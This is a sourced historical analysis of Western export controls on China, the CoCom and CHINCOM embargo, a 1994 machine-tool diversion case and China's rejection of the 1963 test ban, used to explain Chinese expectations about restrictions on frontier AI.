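# Technology denial and arms control in Chinese strategic memory, and what they lead Chinese analysts to expect of AI restrictions

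## Export controls, arms control treaties and the claim that they protect leaders

Technology denial means keeping goods, knowledge or services from a country to limit its military or economic power. The People's Republic of China has faced it since its founding in 1949. The United States and its allies maintained an embargo for more than four decades. Other states wrote nuclear treaties that China denounced, though it later joined the most important one. Exporting countries agreed on lists of sensitive goods without China's participation, and in 2018 the United States barred a large Chinese telecoms company from buying American parts. China has also built its own export controls.

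Chinese officials and scholars draw on these episodes when they judge a new policy, and the episodes they use this way make up their strategic memory. Most recently they have applied it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, a number of scientists and diplomats have proposed controlling these models roughly as governments control nuclear technology. A common Chinese reply is that such rules would protect the countries and companies already ahead. This report calls that effect entrenchment, meaning that a rule makes it harder for latecomers to catch up.

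### Embargoes, unequal treaties and supplier regimes

The Western embargo explicitly targeted China and other communist states. The United States and its allies agreed on what to withhold through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, a member that wanted to sell an advanced machine tool to China had to notify the other members and get the consent of all of them. China had no vote and no procedure for qualifying for better treatment.

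States take on a treaty's obligations by choosing to join, but those obligations can differ between members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and bars every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. China is one of the privileged five because it tested its first device in October 1964, which complicates any account of the treaty as something imposed on China.

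A supplier regime is looser than either, an informal group of exporting states that agree on common control lists without a binding treaty. The main ones are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses). A common list has no legal force until a government copies it into its own law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (European Commission, 2019) states that the European list follows decisions taken in these four groups, and the UK government's control list (2025) marks each such entry with a letter for the regime it came from, such as W for Wassenaar or M for the missile regime. Each member then makes its own licensing decisions. A country outside the group faces the same list in many member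 states, although it had no part in writing it.

Actual arrangements mix these features. Like the supplier regimes, CoCom had common lists and no treaty, but it was an embargo because it had named targets. A member of a supplier regime can also apply a neutral-looking list far more harshly to one buyer than to another. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a "fair, rational and non-discriminatory" regime based on universal participation and democratic decision-making. No embargo could meet that standard, and a suppliers' club falls short on participation. The NPT discriminates between two classes of member, yet the ministry lists China's accession to it as a point in China's favour.

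### How a control works: one shipment of machine tools

A five-axis milling machine cuts metal along five axes at once, which yields light, strong parts. Factories use them to make dies for car body panels and moulds for consumer goods. The machines GAO followed had earlier made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile.

The control list describes a machine tool by properties an engineer can measure, such as the number of axes and how closely the tool returns to the same position, in micrometres. Small differences can decide whether a machine is controlled, so the lists include testing rules. A builder can certify a model by averaging results from five machines, and a model that escapes control by less than 0.7 micrometres should have its accuracy confirmed again every eighteen months. Some AI rules similarly use a compute threshold, which is based on the number of operations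 used to train an AI model.

In May 1994 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, which was closing a plant in Ohio, applied for licences to export machine tools to CATIC, a Chinese state company that bought for both the military and civil aviation. CATIC was to use them to make parts for 40 airliners under a joint programme called Trunkliner. Of the 32 tools, 19 needed individual licences, including ten five-axis machines. The Commerce Department, which issues the licences, argued about the application all summer with the Defense Department and three other agencies. Defense intelligence analysts calculated that the tools had more capacity than 40 airliners required. The named end user, a machining centre in Beijing, did not exist yet. Commerce answered that the machines were between 9 and 26 years old and that China could buy equally good or better ones elsewhere.

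Commerce approved the sale on 14 September 1994, with conditions. CATIC had to store the tools in one place until the centre was ready, use them only for Trunkliner-related work and promise as much in writing. McDonnell Douglas had to send in quarterly inspection reports, and meters on the machines would record their running time. (One official had pointed out that a meter may show how long a machine has run but not what it has made.)

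The last part is the end-use check. Officials can vet the buyer before granting a licence or inspect the goods after delivery. In this case they did not vet the buyer because there was no factory to visit, and the seller carried out the check after delivery. After taking an inventory in March 1995, McDonnell Douglas reported that six tools had gone to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighters, cruise missiles and motorcycles and had no role in the airliner programme. US embassy staff did not visit Nanchang to confirm this because the Chinese government objected to American checks after shipment. Commerce suspended the licences for four machines still in the United States and refused to let the diverted ones stay where they were. By August 1996 all of them were in Shanghai, and GAO found that they had been moved before anyone could misuse them.

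An American licensing officer could conclude from this that the conditions worked and that the diversion showed why they were necessary. A Chinese factory manager might instead remember old machines that came with meters, usage logs and foreign inspectors. China has since adopted much the same controls for its own exports. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists exporter registration, licences, control lists, and end-user and end-use certificates.

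### Two claims inside the entrenchment claim

People who say that a restriction "protects the leaders" usually mean both that the states imposing it intend to keep their lead and that it leaves the gap between leaders and latecomers wider, or slower to close, than it would otherwise have been. These claims need different evidence. Evidence of intent includes records of deliberation, who gets an exemption, and whether the restriction also binds the states that wrote it. Showing the effect requires measuring the gap over time and estimating what would have happened without the restriction, and that estimate is nearly always the weak part.

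Whether export controls were meant to keep China behind and whether they did so are separate questions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the gap between American and Chinese semiconductor manufacturing had narrowed rapidly since 1986, although Washington controlled exports of some of the equipment involved. This counts against a simple version of the claim that the controls worked, but does not refute it, because the gap might have closed faster under free trade. The general American policy was to approve applications unless the item would make a direct and significant contribution to specific areas of China's military, which is a narrower aim than keeping China behind in everything. The same report found that US agencies had never assessed whether China could get the equipment elsewhere or how the exports together affected American security, so the US government was in a poor position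 to say what its controls achieved.

Industry officials told GAO in 1996 that China could not yet mass-produce four- and five-axis machine tools to Western standards, and some put that goal five to ten years off. Since the two controlled industries had quite different gaps, something besides the controls must have mattered, perhaps the difficulty of the product or the willingness of other countries to sell.

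Controls can also protect leaders without being intended to, and this case is at least as relevant to AI. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the nuclear-technology analogy trap"), argue that controls as strict as those on nuclear technology would make AI less open, could widen an "intelligence divide" between haves and have-nots, and could speed up the concentration of power. Their argument does not depend on bad motives. A safety rule written in good faith can protect leading companies if compliance has a fixed cost that large companies can easily afford but small ones cannot.

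The claim also has to specify whose intent and which latecomers it means. In the machine-tool case, the United States did not have a single intention, since the Defense Department wanted to limit Chinese capacity while Commerce wanted the sale to go through. The tools were worth about $5 million, and CATIC had written that their purchase would have a "big influence" on an airliner programme reportedly worth $1 billion. The claim also depends on the period considered, because a cut-off that hurts a buyer for five years may push it to build a domestic industry it would not otherwise have built.

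### How analogies guide judgement, and how they mislead

Officials interpret unfamiliar situations by comparing them to familiar ones. The historian Ernest May argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American policymakers do this constantly and mostly badly, using the first parallel that comes to mind without looking for others. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis added a psychological explanation, that people overlearn from dramatic events they or their country lived through and pay more attention to what happened than to why.

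Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) gives the most precise account of what an analogy does. An analogy helps a decision-maker define the situation, judge the stakes, find a course of action and weigh its chances of success, morality and dangers. Khong's main case was the American escalation in Vietnam in 1965. President Johnson's advisers saw the Korean War as a reason to intervene, but also as a reason to avoid the harshest options, because China had entered that war in 1950. Likewise, an analyst who sees a proposed limit on AI models as a new CoCom already has a diagnosis (containment), a stake (national development), a remedy (self-reliance) and a moral verdict before reading the proposal.

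Su and Jia test analogies using the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, which holds that a sound analogy matches the relations between things rather than their surface features. They think the comparison of AI with nuclear technology fails this test. On their account, the two are similar mainly in that each stands out from the other technologies of its time, and they consider this kind of similarity perhaps the most misleading of all. The test applies equally to analogies that Chinese writers favour. By that test, an AI rule resembles CoCom only if a closed group writes it, it names China as its target, and the group's members actually control the supply.

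A harder problem is that people also cite history to win arguments. In 2025 "Zhong Sheng", a pen name that *People's Daily* uses for commentary on foreign affairs, repeatedly cited the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 to argue against the Trump administration's tariffs. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, interprets this as an attempt to influence debate inside the United States, though the writers may also believe the parallel. Khong could answer sceptics because declassified papers and interviews showed officials using the same analogies in private. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for recent decisions in Beijing. The safest evidence is therefore a text that names a precedent and reasons from it. If a text only sounds like an older one, the older text's influence is an inference that may be wrong.

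### Who speaks for Beijing

Chinese sources carry very unequal weight. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) sorts them into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative, following Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment. A statement in the name of the government outranks one from the Foreign Ministry, which outranks a spokesperson's answer at a press briefing. Among newspapers, only *People's Daily*, the organ of the Communist Party's Central Committee, can speak for the leadership, and it does so only in editorials and in lower-ranking articles signed "commentator", not in ordinary signed columns.

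A high-ranking document can still be uninformative. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* cites the party's goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century, a phrase that could describe several quite different armies. Such documents also serve to deter foreigners and please a domestic audience. They establish the official position, which can differ from what officials privately expect.

*Global Times* causes the most confusion abroad. It belongs to *People's Daily* but has to fund itself, and *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes it as a channel for deliberately vague signals. The Lowy Institute says it has some official sanction, but that it is hard to measure how much. Other commercial media, including business and technology sites, have no authority to speak for the state, though censors limit what they can publish.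 They are useful for seeing which historical comparisons are in circulation.

Scholars explain their reasoning at length in journals, as Su and Jia do in their article in a Peking University journal. Both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and they had a state research grant, but that does not make their view policy. The Asan Forum article notes that well-informed experts can be hard to tell from merely prolific ones, and Wuthnow, Ji and Gilroy (2021), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Chinese Academic Publications*, proposed a way to identify scholars with observable policy influence. Journals are most revealing on questions that the party has not yet settled. AI governance has been one of those for much of the period since 2023, so scholars can be expected to disagree. A contributor to a Brookings guide to reading about China treats any finding that all Chinese voices agree as a warning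 sign.

### The episodes in order

- 1949–1994: the Western embargo, for some years stricter towards China than towards the Soviet bloc
- 1963: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which China refuses to sign
- 1968–1992: the NPT, from denunciation to accession
- 1989: sanctions after the Tiananmen killings; in 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement starts work without China
- 1987–2004: disputes over missile exports and, in 1993, the search of the cargo ship *Yinhe*, which Washington accused of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran
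- 1996: China signs the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty
- 2004: China joins the Nuclear Suppliers Group
- 2018: the US Commerce Department cuts off the telecoms company ZTE
- 2020: China passes its Export Control Law; in December 2024, by the count of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the UN General Assembly adopts China's resolution on peaceful uses of technology for the third time
- 2023–2025: proposals to govern AI on nuclear lines, and Chinese replies
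- 2026: restricted AI models and calls for a slowdown

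## The Western embargo on China and the China differential, 1949–1994

The United States and its allies began coordinating their export controls in November 1949, less than two months after Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic. Their main concern was the Soviet Union. Within three years they were controlling exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union, and several of the allies soon wanted to end the stricter treatment.

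### How CoCom worked

CoCom met in Paris and required unanimous consent, which gave each member a veto over the others' sales, as the Heritage Foundation notes in *Export Controls and the Hard Case of China*. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) counts seventeen members by the end of the 1980s: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The committee worked in near secrecy, and even in 1988 it rarely disclosed that it had met, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*.

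CoCom kept three lists of goods for trade with the Soviet bloc. Members refused to export goods on the first list, limited the quantities they sold of those on the second, and only monitored trade in those on the third. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament in May 1957 that each list had its own procedure (Hansard, 1957).

A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask the committee for an exception. According to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls, a Western European firm typically played down the strategic importance of its goods, and the Americans tried to stop the sale. One member could veto a relaxation, but the committee could not compel a government to keep enforcing a ban. The economists Gunnar Myrdal and Gunnar Adler-Karlsson thought the allies complied because they feared losing American aid. Some historians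 put more weight on divisions inside the US government over how hard to push the allies.

Historians also disagree about what the system was for. Mario Daniels and John Krige, whose work the same article discusses, argue that Washington built it to defend an American technological lead against both communist countries and allies. Their argument is very close to the entrenchment claim, and it comes from Western historians working mainly with American documents. British documents, by contrast, record officials weighing the controls against trade and the strength of sterling, and using the same legal powers to keep antiques and live horses in the country.

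### Korea and a longer list for China

In 1949 an American company could still get a licence to sell industrial equipment to China if officials were satisfied that it was for civilian use. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, Washington imposed a full embargo in December, and by February 1952 its policy was to deny every licence application, according to the CIA's *U.S. Mechanisms for the Control of Exports and of Transshipments* (1952). American trade with China fell from $191 million in 1950 to $25 million in 1952, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957). Japan, which was under American occupation when the war began, adopted controls that were nearly as strict. A CIA study of its trade found that Japanese firms could freely ship little to communist countries apart from some foods, textiles,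 bicycles, sewing machines, hand-powered farm machinery and paper.

Washington wanted its other allies to follow. At a five-country conference in the summer of 1952, it proposed a separate Far Eastern organisation to control trade with China. Young, an American diplomat, reported in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs* that Britain, France and Canada refused. They would accept only a working group under CoCom, which became the China Committee, or CHINCOM, in September 1952. To compensate, American officials sought a private promise from Japan to embargo more than CHINCOM would require. The Japanese negotiator, Takeuchi, objected to having to promise this in return for CoCom membership, but gave way at two in the morning after what Young called "intense pressure". State Department papers show that Washington decided only in March 1954 to release Japan from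 the promise, and to do so gradually.

CHINCOM members embargoed everything on all three international lists, including goods they were willing to sell to the Soviet Union. They also embargoed the additional goods on the China Special List. The difference between what China and the Soviet bloc could buy became known as the China differential.

The China Committee's *International China Embargo List*, as revised in November 1953, covered jerry cans, electric motors, fork-lift trucks, binoculars, tyres, railway rolling stock and raw asbestos. Members could export electrocardiographs only in small quantities, after making sure they were for medical use, and had to report the sales. The ban on machine tools exempted machines for making needles, pins, buttons and nails.

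The China differential widened in August 1954, when CoCom cut its lists for the Soviet bloc but left the controls on China in place. A consolidated China list of July 1955, preserved in CIA files (1955), runs to more than thirty pages and includes bulldozers, concrete mixers, railway rails and machines for moulding plastics. A count of items would not mean much, since one entry could cover nearly all motor vehicles and another a single chemical. *Summary Report and Recommendations* (1956), an interagency American paper, still gives some idea of the scale. It records that Japan asked in February 1956 for the release of about 130 items.

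Lists this broad went well beyond military goods, as some American officials intended. A National Security Council paper in the State Department's files refers to "the objective of hampering the industrialization of Communist China" and distinguishes it from the narrower aim of limiting China's war potential. So a Chinese historian who argues that Washington wanted to hold back the whole economy can cite American documents for the early 1950s. The allies showed much less sign of sharing that aim.

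### What happened to China's trade

The Eastern bloc's share of China's foreign trade rose from a quarter in 1950 to three-quarters in 1953, according to *Trade with China* (Cole, 1954). Cole, a British economist who wanted the controls relaxed, took the figures from a pamphlet by a body set up to promote trade with communist countries. Total trade grew from $1.2 billion to roughly $3 billion over the same years. This implies that trade with the bloc rose from $300 million to about $2.25 billion, while trade with other countries fell from about $900 million to $750 million. Most of the change in shares therefore came from growth in trade with the bloc.

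Cole thought China had turned to the bloc because nobody else would supply what it needed. The American interagency paper of 1956 also mentions a policy of self-sufficiency within the communist bloc, which would have shifted China's trade toward the bloc even without an embargo. Both causes probably contributed, but the trade totals cannot show how much each did.

British trade shows the effect of the controls more directly. Exports from Britain and Hong Kong to China rose from $256 million in 1950 to $288 million in 1951, then fell to $104 million in 1952. Imports from China held steady at a little over $170 million a year. China could still sell eggs and bristles to the West but could no longer buy much of the machinery it wanted. Countries outside CoCom supplied some of the missing goods. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, exported nothing to China in 1950 but $49 million worth of goods in 1953, largely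 by exchanging rubber for rice.

CHINCOM members soon began making their own exceptions to the controls. A government had to consult the other members before selling the more sensitive goods and show that the West would get something adequate in return. For goods on the China Special List and a few other items, it only had to notify them after the sale. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, warned that the growing use of exceptions had seriously weakened the controls.

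| Year | Exceptions for embargoed goods (Kalijarvi) | China's recorded imports from CHINCOM countries (CIA) | China's recorded imports from all non-communist countries (CIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | $3 million | $80 million | $273 million |
| 1955 | $10 million | $110 million | $321 million |
| 1956 | $79 million | $202 million | $408 million |

By 1956, goods that CHINCOM members had agreed not to sell made up nearly two-fifths of China's recorded purchases from them. Most of these sales came in the second half of the year, under the exceptions procedure that required notice only afterward. Ian Harvey, a British minister, told Parliament that Britain had used this procedure for goods it could already sell to the Soviet bloc (Hansard, *Trade with Russia and China*). Exceptions for goods barred to both China and the bloc were rare or minor, so the allies were eroding the differential while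 leaving the core embargo largely intact.

In June 1957 the CIA estimated that ending the differential would save China about $35 million a year through cheaper transport and lower purchase prices. Much of the saving on prices would come from no longer paying smugglers' premiums. Allowing Western tankers to carry refined petroleum could save another $30 million. If the United States also relaxed its own embargo, China might earn $75 million from exports and from money sent home by Chinese in America, and fuller trade with Japan could bring in a further $50 million. In total, China would be able to import between $35 million and $190 million more a year, but the agency did not expect this to redirect China's trade substantially.

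That range is equal to about 9 per cent to nearly half of China's recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956, which totalled $408 million. The top of the range depended on the United States ending its own embargo and China dropping its restrictions on trade with Japan. If only the allies relaxed their controls, the likely gain was much nearer the bottom. China could already obtain most of the goods by paying more, and the CIA estimate measures that extra expense better than it measures the losses from factories that China built late or badly because it lacked equipment.

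### Britain, Japan and the single list

Britain had recognised the new government in January 1950 to protect its commercial interests, and it held Hong Kong, which depended on trade with the mainland. It also governed Malaya, which produced rubber and was losing a market to Ceylon. A group of British traders known as the Icebreakers campaigned against the embargo, and Beijing encouraged them, playing them off against older trading houses.

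British officials also stressed, according to a record of their talks in CIA files, that they could no longer tell Parliament there was any logic in a separate list when China could obtain the goods anyway. An American review, *Part B Individual Items on Chincom Differential Trade Control Lists*, came close to conceding this. It found that many of the items reached China from the rest of the bloc or by transshipment from the West, and rated about a hundred of them as having the least strategic or economic importance.

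Japan had fewer alternatives to the Chinese market and less freedom to complain. Its requests in 1955 and 1956 emphasized wooden fishing boats and vehicle spare parts. American officials thought abolishing the differential might raise Japan's total exports by about three per cent, more than any other ally could hope for. China had meanwhile imposed a small embargo of its own. It withheld coal and iron ore from Japan to press Tokyo to drop the CHINCOM controls, and it chose to buy rubber in more expensive markets outside the committee's reach.

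The negotiations broke down in May 1957. France proposed ending the differential within a year. The United States offered to lift controls on many items if the others tightened controls on the rest. It later supported a compromise that most members could accept, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May Lloyd told Parliament that "we shall adopt the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc" (Hansard, 1957).

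The change affected only goods that were barred to China but not to the Soviet bloc, which moved to lighter controls or became free of them. Goods barred to both stayed barred. Britain remained in CoCom, and Lloyd said he expected most of the other members to follow its example. They did, which ended the first differential. Britain had broken with the joint policy by announcing that it would stop enforcing part of it, and the unanimity rule gave the other members no remedy.

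Trade did not surge. In a National Security Council discussion reproduced by ICAAD, an advocacy group, Secretary of State Dulles said that volumes were still modest and that the British would now have to blame the Chinese communists for this. President Eisenhower replied that he had long thought most controls on trade with the Soviet bloc silly. The United States nevertheless kept its own total embargo on China until 1971.

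### Forty-two items and the race to sell computers

By the mid-1960s the allies were selling China goods that had been on the embargo list a decade earlier. The French manufacturer Berliet agreed in 1965 to supply 1,035 trucks along with licences to build them in China. Computers, which CoCom had controlled since 1958, were more sensitive because they could help design warheads and guide missiles, and China now had nuclear weapons. At a CoCom meeting in late 1968 the American delegation demanded that no computer covered by the rules be exported to China. Japan had already told Washington that it would not accept tighter controls, and Britain proposed looser ones for civilian computers.

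The outcome was a second China differential, which Gong dates to 1969. To hinder Chinese nuclear tests, CoCom halted licensing to China for 42 items while simplifying it for the Soviet Union. This differential was far smaller than the first, worked through licensing procedure rather than a longer list of forbidden goods, and did not last long. President Nixon lifted the general American embargo in April 1971. Japan then proposed abolishing CHINCOM, which had had little to do since 1957, and the members agreed in January 1972. By March 1975 CoCom had removed 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers.

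American self-interest also worked against the differential. In March 1972 the State Department concluded that it hurt the United States more than its allies. American firms led in avionics, communications equipment and computers, so the controls covered their more sophisticated products while less advanced competitors sold freely. This counts against the idea that export controls simply protect whoever is ahead. Also in 1972, France bypassed CoCom by selling China an instrument for tracking missiles through a Swiss subsidiary.

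In 1975 the American firm Burroughs applied to sell China its B-7700 computer, which it said was no more powerful than machines already sold to the Soviet Union. Washington refused under the remaining control. The computer had many possible uses, so officials would have required strict on-site safeguards, which the Chinese would not accept. Deng Xiaoping, then vice premier, complained about the restrictions to President Ford that December. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, answered that neither China nor the Soviet Union could have a computer that performed ten million operations a second.

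The French subsidiary of another American company, Control Data, had more success selling the Cyber 172. The machine was just as sophisticated, but its buyer wanted it only to process seismic data in the search for offshore oil. The Commerce Department first asked for a guarantee that the machine would stay in official use at one data centre for at least three years. The company then proposed stationing a technician there for eighteen months, and the Chinese agreed in principle, provided he did not have unrestricted access to the computer. Washington approved the sale in October 1976, and the machine arrived in September 1979, more than four years after the application.

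During those negotiations the CIA judged that Chinese computers were about ten years behind American ones and that the industry depended heavily on foreign technology. This large gap followed a quarter-century of controls, but China had also lost Soviet technical help in 1960 and then gone through the Cultural Revolution, so the controls may not have caused it.

### The China tilt and the end of CoCom

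Relations with Moscow changed the policy more than any argument about China did. As détente failed in 1979, the Carter administration began to treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union, an approach that officials called the "China tilt". The Defense Department revised its guidelines so that it could approve the export to China of computers that it would refuse to the Soviet Union. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Washington proposed the same approach to CoCom, and by April 1980 the members had broadly accepted it. This reversed the old differential, under which controls had been stricter on China than on the Soviet Union.

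Computers made up 22 per cent of American export licences for China in 1979 and 41 per cent in 1981. In 1982 Tokyo and Washington agreed to let China have the Hitachi M-180 and the IBM 3033. According to Gong, both were powerful enough to help with nuclear development. That potential use had been the reason for refusing China all computers in 1968. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved China into the licensing group for friendly countries that were not allies.

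Although access had become easier, CoCom members still needed special permission to export controlled goods to China. The Chinese government asked for more access. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKE Beijing telegram 113 to FCO*, a message from the British embassy to London, concerns a Chinese call for CoCom's Cold War restrictions to end.

CoCom's joint controls ended after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, the members accepted an American proposal in late 1993 to disband CoCom. From 1994 each government applied the old controls at its own discretion until a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996.

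### How Chinese historians tell it

Chinese writers usually call CoCom 巴统 (*Batong*), short for the Paris Coordinating Committee. Cui Pi's Chinese history of CoCom and CHINCOM, published in 2005, treats both as part of American Cold War strategy. The best-known account in English by a historian from China is Shu Guang Zhang's *Economic Cold War* (2001). Zhang follows the American embargo to 1963 and judges that its direct economic effect was limited. He considers its political effect more important, because the embargo made China more dependent on Moscow and so added to the strains that broke up their alliance. Some American officials had hoped for this, and the interagency paper of 1956 lists probable "stresses and strains" between China and its Soviet partners among the benefits of the differential. The embargo's contribution to the split is much harder to establish, because the two parties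 also quarrelled over ideology, nuclear weapons and leadership of the communist movement.

Gong, who teaches at Chongqing University, uses archives from China, Japan, the United States and Europe to argue that competition between capitalist countries gradually weakened the embargo, and that CoCom itself became the place where they negotiated its relaxation. This account fits poorly with the idea of a simple blockade. Her choice of subject favours her conclusion, because she follows one technology through the years in which the controls were loosening. A study of machine tools in 1953 would show tighter controls. But the exceptions of 1956 and the British decision of 1957 also fit her argument.

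Chinese trade officials understood these divisions at the time. In 1973 the foreign trade ministry reported that American allies had nearly caught up with the United States in civilian technology and had pulled ahead in some fields. China bought whole plants from Japan and West Germany. In April 1978 the ministry planned to get American technology by "fully exploiting the conflict between the US government and US businesspeople".

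## China's rejection of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1959–1986

The Soviet Union supplied China with much of the machinery that CoCom withheld, and in 1957 it also promised a sample atomic bomb. In June 1959 it went back on that promise. The Soviet Central Committee gave its reason in a letter that an embassy counsellor handed to Premier Zhou Enlai on 26 June (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were negotiating in Geneva over a permanent ban on nuclear tests and had agreed on most of the articles. China had just asked for the bomb and its design data, and the Central Committee wrote that Western governments might wreck the talks if they found out that Moscow was handing these over.

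Soviet experts would keep helping China build a nuclear industry, including plants for fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb). The experts expected this to take at least two years, and China would not need the design data before then. The Central Committee added that if the three powers signed a ban, a Chinese test would give the West grounds to abandon it and blame Moscow. So four years before the treaty, Soviet leaders had told Beijing that a test ban and a Chinese bomb would conflict. Instead, they promised to use Soviet nuclear weapons if anyone attacked a socialist country.

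China made the quarrel public in 1963. Time's *Cold War: The Nonsigners* reported China's charge that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had broken the promise because he wanted "a gift" for President Eisenhower before their talks at Camp David. The letter does link the decision to diplomacy with the West, but it proposes only a postponement. Soviet aid ended entirely soon after the letter, and Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, found that Moscow had not yet delivered the bomb or any key component of a planned plutonium complex. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, begun in 1958, produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964, four and a half years after the letter. Losing the Soviet engineers probably accounts for part of that time, but the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward fell in the same years.

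### What the treaty banned and what it allowed

Instruments could not reliably detect underground tests, so a full ban would have required on-site inspections, and Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many to allow each year. The treaty they concluded with Britain on 25 July 1963 therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. Members also promised not to help anyone carry out a forbidden test, and any member could withdraw on three months' notice.

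The treaty set the same rules for every member, unlike the NPT five years later, but they affected countries unequally because their weapons programs were at very different stages. An underground test requires a shaft or tunnel that will not leak, and it hides the fireball and cloud that scientists study to learn how a bomb performed. The United States carried out its first fully contained underground test in 1957, twelve years after its first explosion. By 1963 the three founding members had data from several hundred explosions and could keep collecting more. China had none and was still building its test site at Lop Nur, in its western desert. It was preparing to set off its first bomb there on a tower, a kind of test it would have given up by signing.

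### The statement of 31 July 1963

Within a week, the Chinese government objected that the treaty restricted testing but not the weapons themselves, so the three powers could go on making, storing and using them. Taiwan Today, a publication of the rival government in Taipei, quotes Beijing as calling the treaty a "dirty fraud". On 7 August China's ambassador to Poland, Wang Bingnan, made China's case to his American counterpart in Warsaw, where the two governments met because they had no diplomatic relations. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), he argued that the treaty made underground testing legal for the United States while tying the hands of peace-loving countries.

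China aimed some of its arguments at Moscow. Beijing denied that Soviet leaders could accept obligations for China. According to a summary from the Wilson Center Digital Archive, it also held that socialist countries could not depend on one socialist country's nuclear weapons, which amounted to refusing the protection Moscow had offered in 1959. Newspaper reports in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, show that Soviet leaders answered in August 1963 that the Chinese could attack the treaty only because Soviet power kept them safe. They added that building a few bombs would overstrain China's economy and leave the country less secure.

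The statement also set out an alternative. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, all countries would declare that they would not use, make, test, stockpile or trade in nuclear weapons, and would destroy those they had. A conference of all heads of government would discuss this and adopt four measures to begin with:

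- dismantling all foreign military bases and bringing home all nuclear weapons kept abroad
- creating nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and an Asian and Pacific area that included China, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union
- ending all imports and exports of nuclear weapons and of the technical data for making them
- stopping all tests, including those underground

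China had no nuclear weapons to destroy, and closing foreign bases would have removed the American forces around it. But if the offer had been accepted, the end to all tests would have stopped China's own programme before its first explosion. Chinese leaders could be fairly sure that nobody would accept it, since the nuclear powers had spent five years failing to agree on much less.

China was serious in demanding that every country take part. Zhou sent the proposal to all heads of government on 2 August, in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed. He was still defending it after China had the bomb. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Zhou Enlai's Discussion with British Minister* (1964), he told Douglas Jay, the British trade minister, that all countries, large or small, with or without nuclear weapons, had a right to speak about weapons that threatened them all.

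### Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Chinese bomb

Washington denied that it had aimed the treaty at China. On 15 August 1963 the State Department rejected a Chinese allegation that the United States and the Soviet Union were colluding to keep China from getting nuclear weapons, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. Records declassified since then and compiled by Burr and Richelson show that the allegation was at least partly true.

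President Kennedy told the National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that the main purpose of the test-ban talks was "to halt or delay the development of an atomic capability by the Chinese Communists". He expected China to be America's chief antagonist from the late 1960s on, and he believed that Moscow also wanted to use a treaty to put pressure on China. Averell Harriman, who would negotiate the treaty that summer, wrote to Kennedy the next day that the United States and the Soviet Union could together compel China to stop its nuclear program, if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities.

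American officials had not worked out how a test ban treaty would stop China from testing if it refused to sign. In February 1963 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for ways to make China sign. In April the Chiefs listed options ranging from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In his covering note, General Curtis LeMay called overt force unrealistic, partly because China might not comply with a treaty it had been coerced into signing.

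On 15 July, with Harriman in Moscow, Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev was not interested in either option. He would not isolate China while France also stayed outside the treaty, and he thought that a China with the bomb would become more restrained. The United States had therefore sought an agreement to stop China's programme, but Beijing was wrong to think that the two powers had reached one. Moscow was willing to apply milder pressure. In October its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, acknowledged to Kennedy that a non-proliferation agreement would make China's political position more difficult.

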